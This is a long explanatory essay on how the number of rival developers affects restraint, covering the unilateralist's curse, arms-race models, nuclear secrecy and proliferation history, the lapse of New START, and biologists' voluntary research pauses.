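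The curse is strongest for acts that are only moderately harmful, because people misjudge those more often. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the act does harm equal to one standard deviation of a typical member's error in judging it. Each member then has a 16% chance of approving the act, and with four members the chance that somebody acts is about 50%. If the harm were twice as large, that chance would be 9% by the same calculation. The calculation assumes that members make separate mistakes, so it overstates how much each additional laboratory raises the risk when laboratories think alike.

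One remedy is for members to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Sharing may not produce agreement, and it is dangerous when they are afraid to release the information itself.

Members who can't communicate can allow for the curse by being more cautious. Each estimates the act's value as if every other member had judged it less favourably, since only then does its own decision change the outcome. In one version of the model, where the true value varies as widely as the errors, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero. With two members, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, only on one above 1. To follow this rule, a developer needs to know roughly how many others could act, which secrecy makes difficult.

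Alternatively, members can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by obeying existing laws, holding a majority vote or following the result they think such a vote would have. If each of five members has a 5% chance of wrongly favoring the act, a majority would wrongly approve it about once in 900 cases, compared with nearly one in four when any member can act alone. National laws don't solve the problem when several countries could act, because the act can still go ahead in the most permissive country, just as it would if the most optimistic member could act alone.

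It is also hard to say who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people can't act because they judged the act harmful and never developed the ability. A vote among active developers would exclude these people and so favour going ahead. A developer that intends to proceed whatever the result arguably shouldn't have a vote.

The main objection is that the same rule can block good acts. Suppose an act would do a lot of good, but each of five people has only a 30% chance of recognising this. If any of them may act alone, the act has an 83% chance of happening, compared with 16% under majority rule. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so a vote among them would have stopped him.

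"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers might have had the group's support if the group had included the public. The paper also accepts that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, when people were too deferential to authority. The case for deferring to the group is therefore strongest when a mistake would be irreversible and a good act could wait a little longer.

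### Small groups and large members

Political scientists usually begin with the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend to provide too little of anything that benefits all their members. Each member receives only a small share of the benefit from its own contribution and can hope that others will contribute instead. Large groups are also harder to organise.

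In *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientist Kenneth Oye applied similar reasoning to states, which have no government above them to enforce their promises. With more states, it is harder to find terms that suit everyone, more likely that one will cheat, and harder to punish the cheat. If one of two states resumes an arms programme, the other can respond by resuming its own. Among ten states, that response would also threaten the eight that kept their word. Oye suggested dividing large negotiations into smaller ones between pairs or regional groups.

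A few large members can sometimes sustain an agreement that benefits many. For example, an inspection agency might cost 12 a year and bring ten states benefits worth 30 in total. If each state receives 3, none will pay for the agency alone. If one state receives 15, it gains even if it pays the whole bill. If two states receive 10 each, neither would pay alone, but both gain by splitting the cost. The economist Thomas Schelling studied the smallest group that benefits from cooperating when everyone else refuses, and Duncan Snidal used the idea in 1985 to argue that a few states could maintain cooperation without a single dominant power. On this view, the distribution of benefits matters more than the number of states.

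Restraint works only if every developer that could cause the harm holds back, unlike inspections, which anyone can fund. If a small laboratory could cause a disaster, the largest developers have to pay, persuade or force it to stop.

### Who must agree, and who could break the agreement?

Imagine twenty firms, ten in each of two countries, that could all build a dangerous technology. If the firms negotiate directly, all twenty must agree. If the governments negotiate and control their own firms, only two parties must agree, although any of the twenty firms could still break the rules.

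A deal is easier to reach when fewer parties must agree to it. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when every party has a veto, as the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council do. If each party has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty, the treaty will be blocked 64% of the time with twenty parties but only about 10% of the time with two. A treaty can avoid vetoes by taking effect without the last few signatures, but the holdouts then remain free to build the technology.

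Monitoring makes it possible to restrain more developers at once, because a cheat profits only until the others notice and respond. Ivaldi and colleagues work out the effect of such delays for two firms. If we extend their calculation to larger groups and assume that developers discount the future at 10% a year, the longest delay that still makes cheating unprofitable is:

| Developers | Longest delay before the others respond |
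|---|---|
| 2 | 7.3 years |
| 5 | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 1.1 years |
| 20 | 6 months |

Inspections every two years could therefore hold five developers to an agreement but not ten. Less patient developers need more frequent checks. At a discount rate of 30%, the limit for ten developers falls to about five months. In a winner-take-all race, inspectors must also find a breach early enough for the others to catch up before the cheater finishes.

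Inspectors also make more mistakes as the number of developers grows. If a yearly check wrongly accuses 5% of innocent developers, it will accuse at least one of five in 23% of years and at least one of twenty in 64%. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a model in which two firms can't tell a rival's cheating from a fall in demand. Their best policy is to respond to every suspicious loss of sales with a price war just long enough to deter cheating, and then return to the agreement. A longer price war would waste profit on false alarms, but without any punishment both firms would be tempted to cheat. Information about individual firms helps more than industry totals because it shows who broke the agreement.

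Good monitoring can also reduce the number of parties that must agree at the start. A government that would quickly notice a new programme abroad can accept the risk of signing before every latent developer has joined. But inspectors usually need permission to enter a laboratory, and a state that fears losing its secrets may therefore refuse to sign. Satellite photographs and records of equipment sales don't require that permission, though they are likely to miss work that needs only a small building and ordinary equipment.

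## What did nuclear weapons show about the number of rivals?

In early 1939 a group of physicists tried to stop publication of the research that led to the atomic bomb. Only a few laboratories were doing that research, and almost everyone the group approached agreed, but the attempt collapsed within about nine weeks. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and the decades since 1939 provide a long record of how developers of a dangerous technology respond to real and imagined rivals.

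### The attempt at secrecy in 1939

A uranium nucleus releases energy when a neutron splits it, a process called fission. If fission also releases two or more neutrons, these may split other nuclei and start a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb. News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had worried about chain reactions since 1933, wanted to know whether fission released neutrons. So did Enrico Fermi at Columbia University and Frédéric Joliot in Paris.

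On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot. He later recalled, in *The Intellectual Migration*, that he wanted physicists in England, France and America to discuss fission privately and publish nothing if it released neutrons. He said he would cable Joliot if his colleagues decided on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He thought every nuclear physics laboratory was studying fission, and he did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

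Fermi and the French both overestimated the competition. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, although Fermi and Szilard led separate teams there. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington had also seen neutrons, but these came out seconds after fission and could not sustain a chain reaction. The measurement took ingenuity and a powerful source of radiation, but not much money. Szilard did his part as a guest at Columbia with borrowed money, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*.

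By mid-March the Columbia teams had found the neutrons too. Szilard and his fellow refugee Edward Teller wanted to keep the result secret, while Fermi thought publication was a basic duty of science. Fermi gave way to the majority and asked *Physical Review* to delay the papers. When the French paper appeared, he decided there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the average number of neutrons per fission, which would decide whether a chain reaction was possible. He expected Joliot to change his mind if the Americans stayed silent, because Joliot would be sharing his results without seeing theirs.

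On 31 March Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, and the Washington group agreed to withhold future papers.

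Joliot refused, and Weart found several reasons why. Joliot disliked secrecy in science on principle. His group thought power stations would come sooner than bombs, and feared losing the money to develop them if others published first. They doubted that everyone would honour an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. An American news release had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had made the same discovery before them, so the secret seemed to be out. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account, blames the refusal on a single published letter.

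Secrecy required every laboratory to agree, so even a handful of laboratories was too many. Szilard's circle had to persuade groups in Paris, Columbia, Washington, Copenhagen, Illinois, Berkeley and Britain. If each of these seven had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree was less than half. One dissenter could decide for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse. The French refused partly because they imagined they had many close competitors. If they had known that only Columbia was close behind, they would probably have felt less need to hurry.

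In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The physicist George Thomson then warned the British government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, three scientists sent the authorities two separate letters, and the news may also have prompted physicists to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Publication helped turn two or three latent developers into active ones.

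Secrecy took hold a year later, although the field had grown. After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but most in the neutral United States continued. Szilard withheld his paper on how to build a reactor. Columbia persuaded Fermi not to publish his measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, abandoned it and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

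In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit asked the editors of American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee published the harmless ones and circulated the sensitive ones among a few researchers. Within weeks it controlled everything that American journals printed about fission. Breit needed the consent of a few editors rather than of every laboratory. He protected authors' credit by promising to publish their papers eventually with the original dates. The war had also changed opinions. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but German troops were now defeating France.

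Secrecy could still alert rivals to a weapons programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He suspected that they were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

### The race with Germany

Britain and the United States began work on an atomic bomb mainly because they feared Germany would build one. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees from the Nazis, worked out in 1940 that it was feasible to separate a bomb's worth of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that undergoes fission most easily.

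American fears peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who led the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own. His warning also supported his case for faster work.

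The United States and Germany were in similar positions until 1942, when the United States moved from research to building factories and German officials decided that a bomb would take immense resources that they could not spare. German scientists continued to study reactors on a small scale. By the end of 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum, Germany had little confidence that an attempt to build a bomb would work.

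The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no significant progress, partly because its agents could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and saw no factories large enough for the work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely but refused to rule it out. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

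In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Alsos mission, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The mission was an Allied team that followed the advancing armies to search German laboratories and question scientists. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the Allies had captured Germany's nuclear materials and scientists the following spring.

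Groves's caution is easier to understand if we compare the harm of stopping too early with the harm of continuing unnecessarily. Suppose that losing the race would have been a hundred times as bad for the Allies as another year of work, and that this work would have prevented the loss. A 2% chance of a German bomb would then have been enough to justify continuing. The Allies could not easily prove during the war that Germany had no hidden programme, so one possible rival could keep the project going for years.

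Only one scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos when the German threat disappeared. The United States was still at war with Japan, and officials had spent about $2 billion and wanted to use the bomb. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, had told President Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if Japan became the target. Some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union. Rotblat later recalled General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, saying in 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though historians disagree about how much this motive mattered. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

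The perceived number of rivals explains more here than the real number. The Allies thought they had one serious rival and expanded their programme enormously just as that rival was giving up. The Germans thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed, so they felt little pressure even as the Allies drew far ahead. Few in the West considered the Soviet Union a competitor, but it was using spies to learn how the American bomb worked, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

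The Manhattan Project, the American programme, also shows that removing a rival may not stop the work. By 1944 the factories were nearly complete, so finishing the bomb cost much less than starting the programme had. An agreement that would have prevented the programme in 1941 might not have ended it in 1944.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and Quaker, worked out equations for arms races in the 1930s. Each state adds weapons in response to those of its rivals, but the cost of the weapons it already has holds it back. For state i, with a stock of xᵢ, a simple version is:

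change in xᵢ per period = k × (all other states' stocks) − axᵢ + g

Here k measures how strongly a state reacts to each weapon abroad, a measures how strongly cost restrains it, and g is the number of weapons it would add each period for other reasons, such as ambition or an old grievance. If n identical states each hold x, the change is (n − 1)kx − ax + g. Their stocks settle where this equals zero:

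x = g / (a − (n − 1)k)

Stocks level off only if a is greater than (n − 1)k. If a is 1 and k is 0.4, then (n − 1)k is 0.4 with two states and 0.8 with three, so stocks level off in both cases. With four states it is 1.2, so each state's reaction to the other three outweighs the restraint of cost, and stocks grow without limit, by close to 20% a period once they are large.

The result changes if each state reacts only to its strongest rival. With identical states, the sum of all the others' stocks becomes a single x, and stocks settle at g/(a − k) as long as a is greater than k. The number of states no longer appears in the formula. With g at 60, each state ends up with:

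| States | Each reacts to all the others | Each reacts only to the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 300 | 100 |
| 4 | No limit | 100 |
| 9 | No limit | 100 |

More states still mean more weapons in total, since nine states with 100 each hold 900. But a newcomer doesn't make the existing states build more unless it becomes the strongest rival of one of them.

Even when each state reacts to all the others, hostility can matter more than the number of states. Two bitter enemies with k at 1.1 would arm without limit, while six mildly suspicious states with k at 0.1 would settle at 120 weapons each. Alliances also change the number of rivals. When Richardson applied his equations to the years before the First World War, he counted four states as two rivals, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other.

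In the equations, governments never anticipate how a rival will respond and never decide that they have enough weapons. Both omissions are serious for nuclear weapons, because a state that can already destroy its enemy several times over gains little from another hundred warheads.

### What happened to the stockpiles

The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces*. Seven states had nuclear weapons then, including Israel and South Africa, neither of which admitted it. There are now nine, but their combined stockpile in January 2026 was 83% below the peak, at 12,187 warheads by the estimate in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

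This is clear evidence against the idea that more nuclear states must mean more weapons. It is weaker evidence that the number of states has no effect, because hostility between states changed at the same time. Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended and the United States and Russia, which held nearly all the warheads, no longer expected to fight each other. In Richardson's terms, k fell sharply for that pair. Arsenals might have shrunk further if India, Pakistan and North Korea had not built nuclear weapons.

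SIPRI counts about 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles, with the rest retired and awaiting dismantlement. Russia and the United States hold about 83% of the 9,745, and the other seven states average roughly 240 each. If China reacted to every other state's warheads with k at 0.4 and a at 1, it would want more than 3,600. If it reacted only to Russia, which has the largest stockpile, it would want nearly 1,800. It actually has about 620, and for most of its history as a nuclear power it had far fewer.

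A smaller k would fit China's arsenal but could not explain why Moscow and Washington built tens of thousands of warheads. The other nuclear states seem to have had a different aim. The Federation of American Scientists said in a statement reported by The Washington Times (2026) that none of them sees a need for more than a few hundred weapons. A state that wants only to be able to retaliate can stop building once it expects enough warheads to survive an attack, even if its rivals have many more.

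The two largest arsenals did not simply follow each other either. According to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, the American stockpile peaked at over 31,000 warheads in the late 1960s and the Soviet one at over 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The American stockpile was shrinking for much of the time that the Soviet one was growing. The United States was replacing many small battlefield weapons with fewer, more accurate ones, so the number of warheads is an imperfect measure of effort. Rivalry among the army, navy and air force, which each wanted their own nuclear weapons, had also inflated the earlier American total.

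Arsenals can also grow without an increase in the number of nuclear-armed states. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that military stockpiles rose by about 130 warheads during 2025. Part of that increase reflects new information about Russia's forces, so the real growth may have been smaller. The world total, which includes retired warheads, fell only because Russia and the United States were dismantling theirs.

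### Why so few states built the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 six states had nuclear weapons, including Israel, and India had tested a device. Only nine have them now. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory.

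Kennedy was warning of what would happen if efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons failed, so the outcome doesn't show that he misjudged the danger. But a count of the states able to build a bomb would have greatly overestimated how many did. Canada, West Germany and Japan had the necessary industry but never built one. Sweden worked towards a bomb for years before giving up.

Many people who feared that nuclear weapons would spread rapidly expected each new nuclear state to provoke others to build them, a pattern political scientists call reactive proliferation. There are clear examples. The Soviet Union responded to the United States. China's first test in 1964 strengthened the case for an Indian bomb, and India's test in 1974 gave new urgency to a programme that Pakistan had begun after losing a war to India. When India tested again in May 1998, Pakistan followed within three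 weeks.

But in other cases the neighbours held back. Egypt did not build a bomb in response to Israel's, and neither South Korea nor Japan has built one since North Korea's first test in 2006. Philipp Bleek, in *Does Proliferation Beget Proliferation?* (2010), concluded that one state's acquiring the bomb rarely leads others to acquire it. Nicholas Miller, in *Nuclear Dominoes: A Self-Defeating Prophecy?* (2014), argued that states did move towards the bomb in response to their rivals, and that American pressure helped to stop them. After China's test, for example, Taiwan began a secret weapons programme, which it later abandoned under American pressure.

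If Miller is right, rivals affect one another more strongly than the small number of nuclear states suggests. A rival's bomb may lead a state to become an active developer for several years without ever finishing a weapon. Bleek's chronology includes about thirty states that at least explored building nuclear weapons, three times as many as built one.

Statistical studies have not settled the question. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, and those with nuclear rivals often faced other threats that could have led them to want a bomb anyway. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), Mark Bell found that most of the usual explanations predicted poorly which states would seek or build weapons. The evidence does suggest that enmity matters more than distance. Pakistan borders both India and China but armed itself against India, while Canada and Mexico have never tried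 to match the United States.

Alliances are probably part of the reason so few states went ahead. An ally that expects the United States to retaliate on its behalf gains less from a bomb of its own, and it risks losing American protection if it builds one. The United States threatened South Korea with that loss in the 1970s. This explanation fits Japan and West Germany well, but not Sweden, which belonged to no alliance when it gave up its programme.

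Allies that lose confidence in American protection may look for another protector before they consider building a bomb. SIPRI reports that in 2025 Germany and several other European states showed interest in nuclear-sharing arrangements with France and Britain, to supplement those that rely on American weapons. President Macron announced in March 2026 that talks were under way. If such arrangements succeed, more states could rely on nuclear weapons for their defence without any increase in the number that own them.

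The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is another possible cause. States without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections, while the five recognised nuclear states promised to work towards disarmament. The treaty gave each member some assurance that its neighbours were not secretly building a bomb. It is hard to tell how much difference this made, since states with no plans for a bomb were the most willing to sign. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed final document, the third in a row to do so.

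Cost also kept some states out, as adoption-capacity theory would predict. Plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium are expensive and take years to build, and other countries can often detect them. Yet North Korea, one of the poorest countries, may have assembled about 60 warheads, according to SIPRI. Cost can delay a determined government, but it doesn't explain why rich countries such as Japan did not build weapons.

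### Three large nuclear powers

For most of the nuclear age, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, could negotiate as a pair because their arsenals were so much larger than everyone else's. Their last treaty, New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (mainly those on long-range missiles and bombers) and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it allowed on-site inspections. It expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

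The growth of China's arsenal makes a new agreement between the United States and Russia harder. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, compared with about 4,400 in Russia's military stockpile. The American stockpile is about 3,700. SIPRI considers China's arsenal the fastest-growing in the world, but even 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 would be only about a quarter of the Russian or American stockpile. China already has more launchers for long-range land-based missiles than either country, though it has far fewer warheads.

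Two states that both insist on parity can settle on any equal number of warheads, but three states that each want as many as the other two combined can agree only on zero. If the United States, Russia and China each had 1,550, the United States would want 3,100 to match the other two together. Russia would then need at least 3,100 to match the United States, and the United States would want 4,650. This can't end while any of them has warheads, because together the three states would always need at least twice as many as they have.

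This is Richardson's model with k and a both equal to 1, where two states can stay level but three cannot. The problem disappears if governments only want to be able to retaliate. Warheads on submarines that nobody can find may deter two enemies almost as well as one, though a government might want enough to threaten both at once. The effect of a third power therefore depends on what the other two want their weapons for.

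American policy has moved closer to matching Russia and China combined. Supporters of a larger US arsenal cite China's new weapons as a reason to deploy more warheads, SIPRI reports. *Садитесь, тройка!*, an October 2026 article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says Washington is not interested in keeping New START's limits because it is reluctant to restrain its own arsenal while China expands. The presence of a third nuclear power does not by itself explain this loss of restraint, because China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and all the treaties that limited the size of the American and Soviet arsenals came later. The number of nuclear powers did not change when New START lapsed, but China had come closer to catching up, and relations among all three states had changed.

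The three governments also disagree about who should take part in talks. The United States wants China included. Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China insists the other two first make deep cuts in their much larger arsenals. Russia also wants future talks to take account of the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. If every government had its way, the two parties to New START would become five.

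Other rivalries connect these five to South Asia. India is developing missiles that can reach all of China, and it still plans for a war with Pakistan. If each state responded only to its main rival, with k at 0.4 and a at 1, and the United States added 100 warheads, China would add 40, India 16 and Pakistan about 6. The effect shrinks at each step, so a chain of separate rivalries is much more stable than a group in which every state reacts to all the others.

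Moscow had offered to keep observing New START's main limits, but President Trump declined. Soon after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months while the two sides talked. But by October, Kommersant reported that the two countries had no treaty limiting their arsenals, no informal understanding and no talks on a new agreement.

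On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen. Their joint statement, published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It contains no limits on weapons, no inspections and no date for talks. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. It proposes that all five freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START.

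A freeze would be harder to verify now than a year ago. Kristensen and Korda note that New START's declarations were a source of official figures on American and Russian forces, and these declarations ended when the treaty expired. Britain and France have also stopped publishing the size of their arsenals. The latest worldwide estimates date from January 2026, a month before the treaty expired, so they cannot show whether the United States or Russia has deployed more warheads since. Each government must now rely more on satellites and spies to judge its rivals, and may prepare for the worst when those sources find nothing, as Groves did in 1944.

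## When have biologists held back, and did it matter how many they were?

In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists asked their colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows they all did. Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal with the physicists' attempt at secrecy in 1939, which had failed in a much smaller field. Biologists have held back at least twice more, over bird flu in 2012 and over "mirror life" since 2024. One of the two superpowers that built biological weapons did not hold back at all, although each had only the other as a rival.

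### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from one species to DNA from another and grow the result in bacteria. Some of them feared creating a germ that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off the two types of experiment that seemed most dangerous. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose method had made the work easy, so the appeal came from people whose own experiments it would delay. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama replied with a 16-page memorandum promising to stop work he had already begun.

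Nobody counted the laboratories that could have ignored the letter, but there were probably dozens. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the meeting that reviewed the pause, held at Asilomar in California in February 1975. About 90 American scientists attended, along with 60 from twelve other countries. Many of them met at the same conferences every year, and informal pressure between them could be effective. In 1971 Paul Berg, who later led the appeal, had postponed one of his experiments after a worried phone call from a biologist at another laboratory.

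More laboratories were also becoming able to do the work, and this seems to have encouraged restraint. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, quotes the historian Sheldon Krimsky, who thought that leading scientists became more worried once people without exceptional skill could use the technique. Until then, the leaders had almost a monopoly on it. Their concern may have been partly self-serving, since Berg and James Watson both noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky.

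The pause lasted just over seven months. On the last morning at Asilomar, the organisers asked for a vote on a statement that would let most work resume under safety rules. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen and Watson, who had both signed the original letter. If every scientist had needed to agree, those few votes would have blocked the rules. But the day after the meeting, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, adopted the statement as interim rules for the laboratories the NIH funded. David Baltimore, another organiser, told Grace that the NIH then supplied more than 90% of research money. Formal guidelines followed in 1976, and the NIH did not relax them much until the end of 1978.

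The NIH did not enforce the original pause, yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed. One reason is that the request was modest. The committee behind the letter had also worried about a third type of experiment, but asked scientists only to weigh it carefully. Baltimore later explained that it would have been harder to get scientists to accept a stronger request. The scientists also knew that the pause would end with a meeting in early 1975, and many of them hoped that regulating themselves would keep Congress from doing it for them.

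### The race for insulin

The rules faced a harder test when a few groups competed to make bacteria produce insulin. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that some observers saw this work as a race whose winner could expect lucrative drug-company contracts and probably a Nobel Prize. The Harvard Crimson (1977) had reported that scientists at the University of California admitted breaking the federal rules while putting a rat's insulin gene into bacteria. A Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments.

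Dozens of laboratories had kept to the pause in 1974, and now one of a handful had broken the rules. The prize had changed, but that doesn't prove it caused the breach, because scientists also broke the rules for other reasons. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes a case in which experiments at Harvard went ahead without the required agreement with the NIH.

Genentech, a new company, won the race to make human insulin in 1978. It did not depend on NIH money, so the guidelines did not bind it. Critics expected companies to ignore the guidelines, but Berg told Grace that industry had followed them more closely than almost any university. Companies could afford secure laboratories, and one that was careless about safety risked having angry neighbours close its plant. So developers who want to make money are not always less careful than those who want scientific credit.

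Berg also believed that the founding of Genentech and its first sale of shares ended Congress's interest in banning the research. The shares went on sale only in 1980, after the main bills of 1977 and 1978 had stalled, so the prospect of a new industry probably mattered more than the sale. By then any ban would have cost investors money and delayed scientists' work.

### The bird flu pause of 2012

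Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. After a public outcry, the leading flu researchers announced on 20 January 2012 that they would stop such work for 60 days. They did not resume until 23 January 2013, so the pause lasted about six times as long as planned.

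CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that 40 scientists joined the pause and later endorsed its end. Several worked at the same institutions, so they came from fewer than 40 laboratories. As in 1974, one funder mattered most. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that an institute of the NIH had sponsored both teams, and that American government agencies also promised to observe the pause. The institute's director, Anthony Fauci, said researchers had been concerned about a moratorium with no end date.

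The pause hurt the two leading teams less than it might seem, because they had already done the experiments and journals published their papers during the pause, in May and June 2012. They kept the credit for being first, and rivals who might have overtaken them in the next round also stopped. Stopping would have been much harder to accept if one team had finished and the other had been a month away.

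The scientists ended the pause themselves. Fouchier told WRVO (2013), an American public radio station, that all 40 had signed to restart the research. But Breindl (2013) reported in *Post-Discussion, Scientists End Voluntary Avian Flu Moratorium* that their letter asked scientists to wait in any country that had not yet decided its conditions for the research. The United States was one such country, so some groups could resume work before others.

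The American government later went further than the scientists had. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous. This pause lasted until December 2017, more than three times as long as the voluntary one, and case-by-case review replaced it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until they had a new policy. A funder can impose a pause without the laboratories' agreement, but it can't stop a laboratory that gets its money elsewhere.

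### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each basic building block. A mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite forms, and immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it. No such organism exists, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, says scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

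In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* against creating mirror life. Their article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, acknowledged that some researchers had already begun working towards it. Several of the 38 had once regarded it as a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. GMWatch reports that Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, was trying to build a mirror cell until she studied the risks and changed direction in 2023.

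These researchers changed their minds by talking to one another and to people in other fields. The New York Times (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, brought together Adamala and others working on mirror cells with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of discussion when any one member of a group could cause harm alone. It was practical here because the people working towards a mirror cell were few enough to invite to one meeting.

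The biologists who held back from making mirror life also gave up relatively little. According to the warning, a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would need large investments, so nobody was close to making one. Individual mirror molecules are useful in medicine, partly because the body breaks them down slowly. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, a statement from the American institute that built the first bacterial cell with a synthetic genome, calls for a halt to efforts to create mirror life but recommends that research on such molecules continue. Chemists can therefore stop working toward a mirror cell and still have a career in mirror biology.

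By 2025 John Glass of the same institute was saying that "pretty much everyone" agreed that creating mirror life was a very bad idea. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes him but adds that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a RAND report of July 2026, says some laboratories have said they aim to build a working mirror cell. RAND suggests someone might go ahead because they reject the warnings, think they can control the organism or want a weapon.

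The same report recommends that the United States work with China and other scientific powers, because an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. An advisory board to the UN Secretary-General also warned about mirror life in 2026, and specialists met in Singapore that September, according to KZ24 News. But neither the warning nor the meeting binds any laboratory. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict. The danger is also uncertain, since nobody has observed a mirror organism. Its structure might make it less able to infect ordinary cells, according to British scientific advisers cited by KZ24 News.

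### Biological weapons

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that it would stop, whatever other countries did. Biological weapons added little to the power of a state with nuclear ones. Scientists such as Matthew Meselson had also argued that American work would show poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass killing. An international convention that opened for signature in 1972 banned these weapons but did not provide for inspections.

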